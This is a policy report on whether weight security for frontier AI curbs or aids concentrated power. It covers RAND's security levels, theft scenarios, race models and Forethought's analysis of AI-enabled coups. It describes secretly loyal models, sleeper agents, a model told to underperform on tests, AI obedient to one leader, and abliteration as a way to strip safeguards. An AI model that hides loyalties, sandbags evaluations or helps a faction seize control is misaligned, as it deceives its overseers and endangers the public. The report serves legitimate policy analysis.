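# Does securing frontier AI model weights reduce or increase the risk of concentrated power?

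## What weight security is, and the two claims about it

An AI model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mostly of these numbers, along with comparatively short instructions for combining them. During training, computers adjust the numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well, and then the numbers stay fixed. To run the model, a computer turns text into numbers, does arithmetic on them with the weights, and turns the result back into text. Everything the model has learned, whether about contract law or breaking into computers, is in the weights, so anyone who copies the weights file has copied the model.

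Weight security means the measures that stop people copying, altering or using a model's weights without authorisation. AI companies have always had a commercial reason to take these measures. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, supplied much of the field's vocabulary. It adds a national security reason, since a hostile state or a terrorist group could put a stolen model to dangerous use.

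Advanced AI might also help a small group gain control over a state, or over the world, that others could no longer check. This outcome is called power concentration, and weight security affects which small groups have the chance to bring it about.

### What a thief gets, and what a customer gets

A leading model costs far more to train than to run. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word). At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are from 2024, and the gap between training and running costs matters more than the exact amounts.

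Someone who steals a model's weights skips the data collection, research and long computing runs needed to train it. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the weights fit together, and the computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the weights anyway. Computing power is a more serious limit than the price per token suggests. Someone with a few servers can run a few copies of a model, while the company that trained it may run thousands at once. For a job such as watching a whole population, a thief without a data centre gains much less from the model than the company does.

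The weights file is small compared with the resources used to produce it. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage estimates that a model with a trillion parameters (individual weights) takes up a few terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Some developers also still had weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

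Most people who use a frontier model, meaning one at or near the leading edge of capability, have no access to its weights. They send text to the company's data centre and get text back. The company can refuse or record requests, limit how many a customer makes, or close the account. Someone who has the weights faces none of these limits, and can also retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests.

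In this report, a holder is the firm, government or joint body that controls the weights and decides who may use the model. An outsider is a person or state with no authorised access to the weights, which includes paying customers. An insider is a person with authorised access, or with authority over those who have it.

The second half of that last definition includes chief executives and senior officials, which matters because people can control how a model is used without possessing its weights. Brundage points out that almost all uses of AI, including research inside the companies, require no direct access to the weights. This helps security, because a company can restrict that access without cutting off its users. But it also means that a chief executive who has never had access to the weights can still tell the staff what to run.

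### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades protection by the attacker it should defeat. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and matched a security level (SL) to each class. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also meets the requirements of SL1 to SL3.

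| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; mass attacks with no particular target |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known hacker gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading cyber institutions in their standard operations | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, in operations that the top states can mount over 100 times a year |
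| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that such a state puts first |

RAND is less confident about SL5 than about the lower levels. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 will "likely" stop its class of attacker, but only that one could plausibly claim this for SL5. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

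In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. The standard is a first draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the main AI companies. It assumes an attacker with about 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

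Two features of RAND's scale bear on concentrated power. First, RAND considers insiders only as potential thieves. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level, and SL3 covers employees who might steal a copy of the weights. Neither level covers a chief executive who misuses a model that hasn't been stolen. RAND does consider a military takeover, but only as one of 38 ways to steal weights. Second, most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign state working in secret, and RAND warns that a company will find security much harder where the local intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

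With present technology, the top level of protection against theft would also take the model away from everyone who now rents it. RAND held that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers. The network that Thiergart and colleagues describe has no connection to outside networks and is used for development, training and internal work. Their main example of a model that needs this network belongs to a company close to fully automating AI research, where the company earns more by using the model for its own research than by serving customers.

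### What weight security leaves exposed

Securing a model's weights does not protect the ideas used to build it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to its report on weights, covers these ideas, which include the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Such techniques halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They are found in code, documents and people's heads, and someone could reveal some of the most valuable ones in a casual conversation.

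A thief who steals a model's weights can use them at once, but one who steals an insight needs chips, data and engineers to build something with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival who had obtained it before publication would have had no model to run, but would have improved every model it trained afterwards. So leaked ideas about training mostly help the well-equipped. A rival state with large data centres can use them to catch up without the weights, while a small faction would have to sell them or use them to close some particular gap. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that cheap techniques for improving a model after its training could let small teams, or even individuals, make publicly available models more capable.

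A company that sells access to a model also exposes the model's outputs. A competitor can train its own model on those outputs, a method known as distillation, and copy some of the capability without the weights. RAND lists distillation as a method of attack and recommends some limits on queries, but Brundage doubts that a company can defend against it without making its product less useful. He also thinks people overrate distillation, since a distilled model may still fall short of the original.

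### Four aims that people run together

"Securing a model" can mean stopping people from copying it, tampering with it, or using it without permission. It can also mean hiding what it can do. A holder can do any of these without the others, and some may increase the concentration of power while others reduce it.

RAND's 2024 report covers only the copying of weights, not tampering or the abuse of legitimate access. Preventing copying limits how many parties have the model.

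Tampering threatens what security specialists call integrity. Thiergart and colleagues list integrity as a separate objective from confidentiality (no copying or leaking) and availability (the system keeps running). Someone who can alter a model undetected could train a secret loyalty into it, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Everyone who later relies on the model, including the holder's own board, has an interest in preventing that. Of the four aims, preventing tampering looks the least likely to help anyone seize power.

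Preventing unauthorised use means controlling who may instruct the model and for what purpose. An employee who runs a version without guardrails for private ends benefits from its capabilities without stealing or altering the model.

These three aims share a weakness, which is that the holder decides what counts as authorised. If the head of a company orders a change to the model through the proper channels, the system will log a routine update. If he also writes the rules of use, his own use is within the rules. Whether security restrains the people at the top depends on whether anyone else has to agree, and whether that requirement is technically enforced.

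Hiding what a model can do is separate from securing its weights, since a company can do either without the other. Legislators, courts and rivals cannot prepare for a capability they have not heard of, so concealing it helps anyone who plans to use it against them. But a company that wants to protect its algorithms has a legitimate reason to say less about its models, even if its weights are perfectly safe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders can partly infer a model's architecture from published benchmark results, and that the idea of a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers) was easy to reverse-engineer.

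### Concentration between holders and within a holder

Power over AI can concentrate in two ways. Concentration between holders depends on how many separate firms, governments or joint bodies have a given capability. Concentration within a holder depends on how many people control it. If five companies had equally strong models, each under a founder whom no board could overrule, concentration would be low between the companies and high within each. A single government project that needed the consent of several independent officials for every major use would be the reverse.

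Theft mainly changes the first number, since every successful theft adds a holder of sorts. Strong security can change both. RAND advises companies to authorise fewer people to access the weights, so that there are fewer potential thieves. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to a few tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND suggests that restricted software interfaces can let many people work with a model while only a few can copy it.

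Even so, restrictions on access to the weight file may lead to restrictions on using the model. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes researchers under strong security who lose wide access to their own company's latest models and wait for approval before running experiments. The essay argues that safety research would suffer. This also matters for concentrated power, because fewer colleagues would know what the newest model can do or notice what somebody is doing with it. Protecting algorithms adds to this, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation their central principle, which leaves fewer people with the complete picture.

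Security practices can also divide control among several people. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models. This rule makes theft harder, and if it applied to the chief executive, it would also hinder him from acting alone.

### The two claims

The case for weight security as a safeguard against tyranny is that it keeps advanced AI from people who would use it to seize power. A thief can run a stolen model without monitoring or refusals, and nobody can recall the copy. People who would steal a model have also shown that they are willing to break rules, whereas a company or an elected government must answer to laws and has something to lose. Supporters also argue that weight security comes first because every other protection depends on it. A restraint on the use of advanced AI, such as a statute or a requirement of two signatures,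 binds only those who hold the model openly, so it is worth little if others have the weights.

The opposing claim is that weight security keeps a model's capabilities in the hands of those best placed to seize power. The holder of the weights already has data centres, engineers, money and often influence with a government, most of which a thief would have to find. If the holder's model is far stronger than anyone else's, the holder has exclusive access to that capability, which a leak could end. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related point about rival states, that a winner whose weights are easy to steal does not stay ahead for long, so better security makes the lead more valuable. The post does not claim that security is harmful on balance.

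Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to restricted access in general. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he does not want openness regardless of the risks. But he worries that safety is becoming the reason for letting a few private firms choose who gets to do frontier research, and he proposes a well-funded research commons instead. Weight security is only part of the restriction he objects to, since a company could keep its weights at SL4 and still let thousands of academics work with the model through an interface.

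The two claims are about different people, and both can be true of the same security measures, but each depends on conditions that may not hold. The first holds only if a thief could run the model at a useful scale and could not have got a comparable one by other means, such as distillation or an openly released model. The second depends on one holder having a long lead. Brundage, writing soon after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. When several firms are that close, securing each firm's weights still leaves several holders, so the second claim is much weaker than it would be if one firm pulled ahead.

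## Threat models: theft by outsiders and misuse by holders

### From a stolen file to power

To gain power from a stolen model, a thief has to copy the weights, remove the safeguards, find computers to run the model on, and put it to use. Weight security makes the first step harder. How much that reduces the risk of concentrated power depends on whether the thief could have completed the other steps.

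As a model gains users, it can be copied from more places, because every data centre that serves customers needs the weights. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects these centres to be much larger than the ones that train models, and worries that companies will protect them less well.

Removing the safeguards is easy. People routinely strip them from models with published weights, using a technique called abliteration. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 models. A thief could probably remove a stolen model's safeguards just as easily.

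Most thieves would be limited by computing power. The amount of work a model can do depends on how capable each copy is, how fast it runs, and how many copies run at once. Stealing the weights makes the thief equal to the developer only in how capable each copy is. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, suggests that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if each needed about as much computation as a human brain. Suppose a company can run 10 million copies and the thief has a thousandth of its computing power. The thief could then run 10,000 copies, each working around the clock at an expert level. That would transform almost any organisation, but the company would still have a thousand times as many.

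How much access to computing power matters depends on the task. Planning a political campaign or searching a constitution for loopholes probably takes few copies of a model. Finding flaws in many military systems at once would take more, and automating AI research would take a large data centre running continuously.

### A rival state, a military faction and a criminal group

A rival state is the thief best able to use stolen weights, since it already has data centres, engineers and an army. How many copies of a stolen model it could run is disputed. Aschenbrenner thinks China may well be able to build bigger data centres than the United States. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that China makes few advanced chips and cannot build stronger models than America's without American chips. He was writing about training models, but running stolen copies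 takes chips too, so if he is right, export controls on chips would also limit what China could do with stolen weights.

Even a modest supply of chips might be enough for repression, though. To watch and censor its own people, a government only has to be stronger than they are, which it can be while lagging behind the United States. So theft by an authoritarian state might make power less concentrated among countries but more concentrated within the country that stole the weights.

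A military faction already has weapons but needs to stop everyone else from using theirs. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and says a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. A few copies of the model might help them do that by breaking into military communications and spreading the impression that the coup has already succeeded. But the faction would need computers to run the copies, and seizing a large data centre would reveal the plot. If the government had already put the same model to work on defence, it could also run it on far more machines.

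In Forethought's story of a military coup, officers with clearance to use the most advanced hacking tools use them to take over an AI system that advises the rest of the armed forces. They then use the system to tell everyone that the coup has broad support. Because the officers steal nothing, protection against outside thieves would not stop them.

A criminal group could extort money or cause terrible damage with a few copies of the model, but it would struggle to govern anything. It could affect the concentration of power mainly indirectly, by selling the weights to a state that has the data centres to use them or by causing a disaster that someone else exploits. Forethought lists catastrophic misuse of AI among the kinds of turmoil that might make coups more likely. A frightened public may also accept emergency powers it would otherwise resist.

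Theft by a well-equipped state is the main worry for power concentration. Factions and criminals are dangerous, but with the same stolen weights they are much further from controlling a country than a state would be.

### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

Aschenbrenner argues that a state that steals a finished model gets the benefit of its rival's money, researchers and years of work by copying a single file. He wrote in Situational Awareness that stealing GPT-4 would do little for China. He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, just before its developer sets it to work on building better models. China could then start the same process, and America would lose its lead.

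Aschenbrenner wants America to have the lead partly for safety. A country one or two years ahead could spend an extra six months checking that its most powerful systems do what their makers intend, but a country only one or two months ahead could not, and he expects it would take enormous risks to stay in front. He also warns that Russia, Iran and North Korea could steal from a poorly protected company too. In his view, America's lead would be no comfort if dozens of reckless governments had weapons designed by stolen AI.

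Aschenbrenner thinks private companies cannot provide the necessary security alone. An unnamed security expert he cites estimated that China could probably still get the weights after an all-out private effort if it made this its first priority, and that only something like a government project could bring its chances below 10 per cent. His proposed measures include data centres with no outside connections and the physical security of a military base, staff who work in secure rooms under constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave, and approval from several people before any code runs. These take years to build, so he wants companies to start long before their models justify them. He accepts that security slows research, but he would rather America worked at 90 per cent of its present speed and kept its lead than lost the whole lead to theft.

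This is a strong argument about China, at least if a model that automates AI research is as decisive as Aschenbrenner expects. But the figure for China's chances is one anonymous person's estimate from 2024. Aschenbrenner is also mostly concerned with which country has the strongest AI, rather than who controls it inside that country. Inside a country, requiring approval by several people would hinder a chief executive or a general who wanted to act alone, but limits on leaving would help him, because anyone who knew what he was doing would find it harder to walk out.

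### Could a theft end a leader's dominance?

If it is dangerous for one group to have a far stronger model than anyone else, stealing that model might seem to make the rest of the world safer. For example, someone who plans to seize power by hacking an army's robots has to be much better at hacking than the defenders. A second party with the same model can find the same flaws and fix them.

Forethought gives this idea some indirect support. It rates the risk of a coup as very high when only one actor has access to a dangerous capability, and lower when access is broader. But the broader access it has in mind is for auditors, government AI safety institutes and representatives from different branches of government, with several parties monitoring how they use the capability.

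A thief is a poor substitute for these people. If an American president were the only person with full access to the leading model and turned it against Congress, a stolen copy in China would not make Congress any safer. The Chinese government would have little reason to repair America's defences, and the president could cite the theft as grounds for emergency powers. The theft would also give the model to a second holder, one less accountable to courts, voters and journalists than the president.

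A public leak would give the model to legislators and rival companies as well as criminals. The legislators and rivals would still have less computing power than the original holder, and nobody could take the model back from people who misused it. Deliberate sharing with trusted bodies has most of the same benefits at less risk. Theft is therefore a useful check on power only in the narrow case where the holder refuses to share, nobody can force it to, and the copy reaches someone who will protect the people under threat. An employee smuggling the weights to a legislature with its own data centre might meet these conditions, but theft by a foreign intelligence service almost certainly wouldn't.

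### Misuse by the holder

A leader who already controls a model does not need to steal it. Forethought focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, planning and hacking. It identifies three ways such systems would make it easier for a small group to seize a state in what it calls an AI-enabled coup.

One is singular loyalty, meaning that AI systems openly obey one person or a few. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order or stall. A leader who replaces them with obedient AI systems no longer has to win them over. Singular loyalty can arise without a plot. In one of Forethought's illustrations, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers, and some staff want it to refuse unethical instructions as well as illegal ones. Managers object that this would harm productivity, and they win. The AI workforce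 will therefore carry out any legal instruction, including some that could later make a coup possible.

Secret loyalty is harder to notice. Training it into a major model today would take a lot of technical work, and some of the people doing it might reveal it. If AI systems did the work instead, a chief executive could order them to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation could do the same to its successors, and one of them could eventually control military robots. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them, but Forethought says that the deception that models could be trained to carry out in 2025 was basic and easy to discover.

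The third is exclusive access. It could arise because fewer companies can afford to compete, or because one company automates its research first and gains a large lead. It could also arise inside a company, since companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and those months will matter more if AI progress speeds up. Leaders might also hide how good their systems are, for instance by instructing a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests.

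These dangers reinforce each other. Openly obedient AI systems can build secretly loyal ones, and someone with exclusive access to the best hacking and research tools can hide a loyalty that outside auditors, without those tools, cannot find. Forethought describes four ways a leader could use military AI to take power: a command structure that puts one person's orders first, secret loyalties, hacking, and secretly building a new force. The first three work only if the armed forces have already deployed such AI.

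Protection against copying does not prevent any of this, and it can help a leader who wants exclusive use of the model. As models become more dangerous, a company has good reason to withhold the strongest ones from the public, and then from most of its own staff. Forethought warns that these limits may not apply to the chief executive. He could demand full access without monitoring, arguing that it makes him more productive or reduces the company's legal liability, and a head of state could demand the same for national security. Employees would struggle to refuse. Restrictions that each make sense as protection against spies and terrorists can together leave one person with a capability that nobody else can use or inspect.

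Forethought still recommends strong security, because the same controls can stop people from tampering with a model or using a version without safeguards. But it insists that these controls be robust against senior executives, which takes different engineering from keeping out foreign hackers. A determined leader might still remove them, but Forethought argues that many people would seize power only if it were easy, so controls that make it harder could prevent most attempts.

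It is unclear how likely any of this is. Forethought's coup scenarios are hypothetical, and they depend on armies and governments giving AI systems a great deal of authority. Still, the leader in each scenario already has access or can demand it, so for someone in a senior position, misuse takes fewer steps than theft.

### Who holds the weights, and who can stop them

Who is best placed to misuse a model, and who might stop them, depends on the custody arrangement. The table sets out four arrangements, drawing on Forethought's account of where the checks lie.

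| Who holds the weights | Who could misuse them | Who could stop the misuse |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | Its chief executive and a few senior staff | The board, employees, and a government that knows what the firm has |
| Several firms | The leaders of any of them; officials with influence over all of them | The same people, plus rival firms with comparable models |
| One government | The head of state, senior officials, the head of the project | Legislators, courts and allied states, if they have real access |
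| A firm and a government jointly | Either partner, if it can run the model alone; both, if they collude | Each partner, if major uses need both; outside bodies |

Even with the police and the army, a state can't easily control a firm that gets far enough ahead. In another of Forethought's stories, a company automates its own research, then factories and robots, and grows enormously rich. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has his robots build an army of small drones. The government has the legal authority to stop him but uses it too late.

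Several firms can watch one another, since each has the expertise to spot a rival's malpractice and a commercial motive to expose it. A government can also buy from more than one of them, so that a secret loyalty in one firm's systems does not affect the whole army. Forethought still sees a serious risk with several equally capable firms, because the leaders of any one of them could abuse their position.

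A single government project would have no such rivals. If its systems were far ahead of everyone else's, outsiders would lack the skill to check them for secret loyalties. The project could check them itself, but the AI it relied on to do so might have the same loyalties. Its leaders would also have easy access to the army and the courts' enforcement powers. Legislators and judges would have formal power to restrain those leaders, but its effectiveness would depend on whether they had their own experts and their own access to the systems.

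Joint custody could be the best or the worst of these, depending on its terms. Forethought favours contracts that let a company and a government each veto especially dangerous projects, because neither can rewrite such a contract alone. A would-be dictator has to win over the other partner if every major use needs both signatures, but letting either side run the model by itself adds a second possible abuser. A company that depends on the government for money and protection may also approve whatever the government proposes.

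### Does security justify a single project?

Aschenbrenner's argument leads naturally to one large government project, and some American proposals would merge the country's efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental tasks people can. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, examines whether better security would justify such a merger.

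They accept that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer separate systems to defend, more money, and the best security the government can offer. But it would also be a more tempting target. A national project would show China that America considers AGI decisive, which might lead China to attack sooner and harder. The project might also employ more people than the labs it replaced. In discussing the paper, they gave the example of a government replacing three labs of 100 employees each with one project of 1,000, which would give thieves more people to bribe or deceive.

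One reader objected that several projects together are only as secure as the weakest of them, because a thief needs to rob only one. A second reader put invented numbers on the problem. Suppose a thief has a 50 per cent chance against a single project. With three projects the thief has to divide the effort, so suppose the chance against each falls to 33 per cent. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 per cent. For three projects to be as safe as the single one, the thief's chance against each would have to fall to about 21 per cent. (The comparison is kinder to multiple projects if the attempts are not independent, for example because all three use the same software and a flaw in it exposes them all.)

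The paper replied that several projects need only be secure enough for the danger, even if a single project would be more secure. It predicted that the American government would be able to bring between two and five projects up to SL4, and perhaps SL5. If the government could hold the chance of theft to 2 per cent at each of three projects, the chance of at least one model being stolen would be about 6 per cent, and many people might accept that risk to have three holders.

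This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on a level of security that nobody has yet shown to be possible, and Hadshar and Davidson say they are not experts on the question. If no project reaches that level, the weakest-link objection holds, because each additional project gives a thief another chance. The choice is then between a higher risk of theft and a higher risk of abuse by the sole holder.

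Another objection is that the authors should compare the two arrangements at the same level of capability, not at the same date. A single project with more resources might build a dangerous model earlier, but the objector argued that at any given level of capability it should still be the safer place to keep the weights. The authors replied that even then China would try harder to steal weights from a national project than from a private company, because it would see the project as an American attempt to dominate.

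They tentatively conclude that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power so heavily, though they call the question very unclear. Their view depends partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals is below 10 per cent. Someone who puts it much higher might prefer a single project that could slow down. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one is chosen.

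One of their proposals would limit the leading project's advantage by requiring it to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) used for its best model. It would still keep its strongest model secure. Another proposal is a central project that does only the initial training and safety testing, then shares models close to its best with companies that adapt them and sell access. Both would tightly control some weights while sharing capability, but a project that had become very powerful might stop complying.

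### The argument against secret development

Security against theft often comes with secrecy about what a developer has built. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued against such secrecy in a 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expected companies to conceal their most advanced systems for months while using them to speed up their own research. A small team would have to judge whether the systems were trustworthy, and a small group of executives and officials would decide which of the team's warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought this would make it more likely that people lose control of AI and that a few people use it to take power.

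His argument against hiding capabilities is compatible with strong weight security. But when a model's capabilities are announced, rivals learn what is worth stealing. Aschenbrenner's favourite example of useful secrecy comes from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly kept his measurements of graphite unpublished. German scientists had mismeasured graphite themselves and, with nothing to check their result against, chose a worse material for their reactor, which Aschenbrenner believes doomed their bomb project. But Fermi was withholding a technical result, and the public could have known about and debated the American bomb project without learning anything about graphite.

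Forethought would divide the information in a similar way. The public would get redacted accounts of what the systems can do, how developers use them and what rules they follow. Many employees, expert bodies and legislators from all the main parties would get fuller accounts. When Forethought published this in April 2025, no American law required companies to tell the public what their internal models could do.

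### The open-weights letter and Amodei's reply

The dispute over who should have the weights became much more public in July 2026, amid reports that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend after publication, although both sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not sign.

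The signatories argue that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe. Thieves can breach it, and it can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If the most advanced AI is limited to a few closed models, a few providers control a critical technology, and one failure can do enormous damage. Open weights let other organisations run, study and adapt a model without anyone's permission. The signatories concede that a developer loses control over the weights after releasing them, and that modified copies are hard to trace.

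In a reply published on Anthropic's website a few days later, Amodei denies that the company has ever sought a ban on open weights. He calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agrees that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He disputes that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he suspects it helps attackers more, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending a population takes years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and would judge each model's risk by the results.

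The two sides worry about different holders of concentrated power. The letter's signatories fear dependence on a few companies. Amodei's first concern is an authoritarian government that builds stronger AI than America has and uses it for military dominance or to repress its own people. He does not directly answer the complaint that a handful of American firms, including his own, would control the best models. Both sides also have money at stake. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or applications that benefit from free models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

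The letter's argument works better against a monopoly in the AI market than against exclusive access. Its signatories want cheaper, specialised models for everyday work, and they expect customers to keep using the strongest models for the hardest problems. They do not ask companies to publish the weights of those strongest models. A legislature or a rival company could use open models to check a closed model's owner if those models stay close behind. If they fall far behind, the owner has exclusive access however many people download them. In 2026 the gap was small enough that people could dispute it. CBS News reports that the Chinese company Moonshot ranked its open model Kimi K3 behind the best OpenAI and Anthropic models overall but claimed that it beat some of them at particular tasks.

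Amodei's worst case is a model that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. This involves no theft, and the weights might be perfectly secure. He proposes to prevent it by keeping advanced chips out of China and stopping Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs. Both measures would limit what an authoritarian government can build, which matters because better security only protects its monopoly once it has such a model.

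## Race models: what harder theft does to the contest

Better security protects a developer's lead. It may also make developers compete harder for the lead, because people try harder to win something they expect to keep. If so, weight security could speed up the race to powerful AI and leave the winner further ahead.

### The racing argument

According to the Effective Altruism Forum post mentioned earlier, better security makes a state's lead more valuable. It also makes losing worse for rivals, which can no longer catch up by stealing the winner's weights, so both sides have more reason to race.

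*Hot Take*, another post on the same forum, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody could profit from training one, and only a philanthropist would pay for it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate everyone else, and the incentive to get there first would be huge. The real world is somewhere in between, and better security moves it towards the second extreme.

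A simple contest illustrates the size of the effect. Two equally able sides, A and B, choose efforts x and y, measured in the same units as the prize. A's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, x/(x + y). With probability q the loser steals the winner's weights and the two end up equal. Otherwise the winner ends up D better off than the loser. On average, then, winning is worth (1 − q)D more than losing, and A chooses x to maximise

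(1 − q)D × x/(x + y) − x.

An extra unit of effort raises A's chance of winning by y/(x + y)², so A stops adding effort when (1 − q)D × y/(x + y)² = 1. B faces the same problem and chooses the same effort. Setting y = x turns the condition into (1 − q)D/(4x) = 1, so

x = (1 − q)D/4.

With D = 100, the results are:

| Chance of theft (q) | Effort by each side | Chance that one side ends up far ahead |
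|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 22.5 | 90% |
| 0 | 25 | 100% |

Cutting the chance of theft from 50 to 10 per cent makes each side work 80 per cent harder. Neither side gains, since each still has an even chance of winning. But the contest is now much more likely to concentrate power by leaving one side dominant.

Better security in one state alone can have this effect. Suppose A cuts its risk of theft to 10 per cent while B's stays at 50 per cent, and ending up equal is worth halfway between winning and losing. Both sides then raise their effort from 12.5 to 17.5. B does so because losing has become worse.

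This illustration assumes that the sides are equally strong, that both know q, that they compete once, and that theft happens only after one side has won. It also assumes that theft closes the whole gap, which it wouldn't if the thief had far fewer chips. If theft closes only half the gap, the same improvement in security raises each side's effort from 18.75 to 23.75, or 27 per cent. The value of q is also unlikely to stay fixed. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that companies would probably tighten security after a theft, so a thief might get only one chance. Effort could mean buying more chips or, much more worryingly, skipping safety tests.

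### Theft before anyone has won

A spy can also steal a model before the race ends. The leader then has less room to slow down, as Aschenbrenner warned.

tlevin, a user of the forum LessWrong, gives an example. A company or country, X, has a model that can automate 90 per cent of AI research. At full speed, X could use it to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in about eight months. Its rival, Y, has a fifth of the computing power. At the low end of X's estimates, Y needs 12 months to build a similar model and another five to reach superintelligence. X therefore has 17 months, enough to spend more than half its computing power on safety and to negotiate with Y. If Y has X's weights, the low estimate falls to five months, less than X needs at full speed.

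Y would probably take much longer than five months. The central estimate for Y, with a fifth of the computing power, is 40 months. But X is frightened of losing and can't rule out five months, so it races. The theft also lets Y use a better model for research in its data centres, which could speed up progress even if X did nothing differently.

Another commenter in the thread describes how this might happen. A company builds a model for commercial reasons that speeds up AI research tenfold, and China steals it because security is weak. The American government then imposes strict security on the company. Later models are safe from theft, but America has to race to stay ahead of China, which now has a strong research tool. This may be the most dangerous order of events, because the competitors are close and the winner can expect to keep its models from being stolen. Strong security from the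 start would have left America with a bigger lead and a better negotiating position.

These examples are a good answer to the racing argument if the leader uses its extra time well, but it could also use that time to secure its own dominance. tlevin worries about this and wants transparency as well as security, so that the public knows when a developer has such a model and can press it to share power. tlevin also accepts that having more AGI projects would probably be better if AI-assisted coups were likely, AI with the wrong goals was unlikely, and a small lead gave no large offensive advantage.

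### Does fear of theft discourage investment?

If everyone expects theft, they may all invest less. That would slow the race, but it might also leave less money for safety research. Some states might also spend on spies instead of building their own models.

So far, fear of theft doesn't seem to have discouraged investors much. *Hot Take* raises this as a puzzle for its own argument. Governments could probably already steal the leading companies' models, so investors should expect to lose their returns, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the explicit aim of building AGI. Investors are probably undeterred because a company can keep its customers, and so still make money, even if a foreign intelligence service such as China's copies its model.

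The racing argument is therefore weaker for companies seeking profits than for states seeking military dominance. A government that wants AI to give it a lasting advantage over a rival loses most of that advantage when the rival steals the model. If governments come to fund and direct more of AI development, security will have more influence on how hard they race.

### Published race models

The closest published models leave out theft but include factors that theft would change. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much the teams mind losing to each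 other. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

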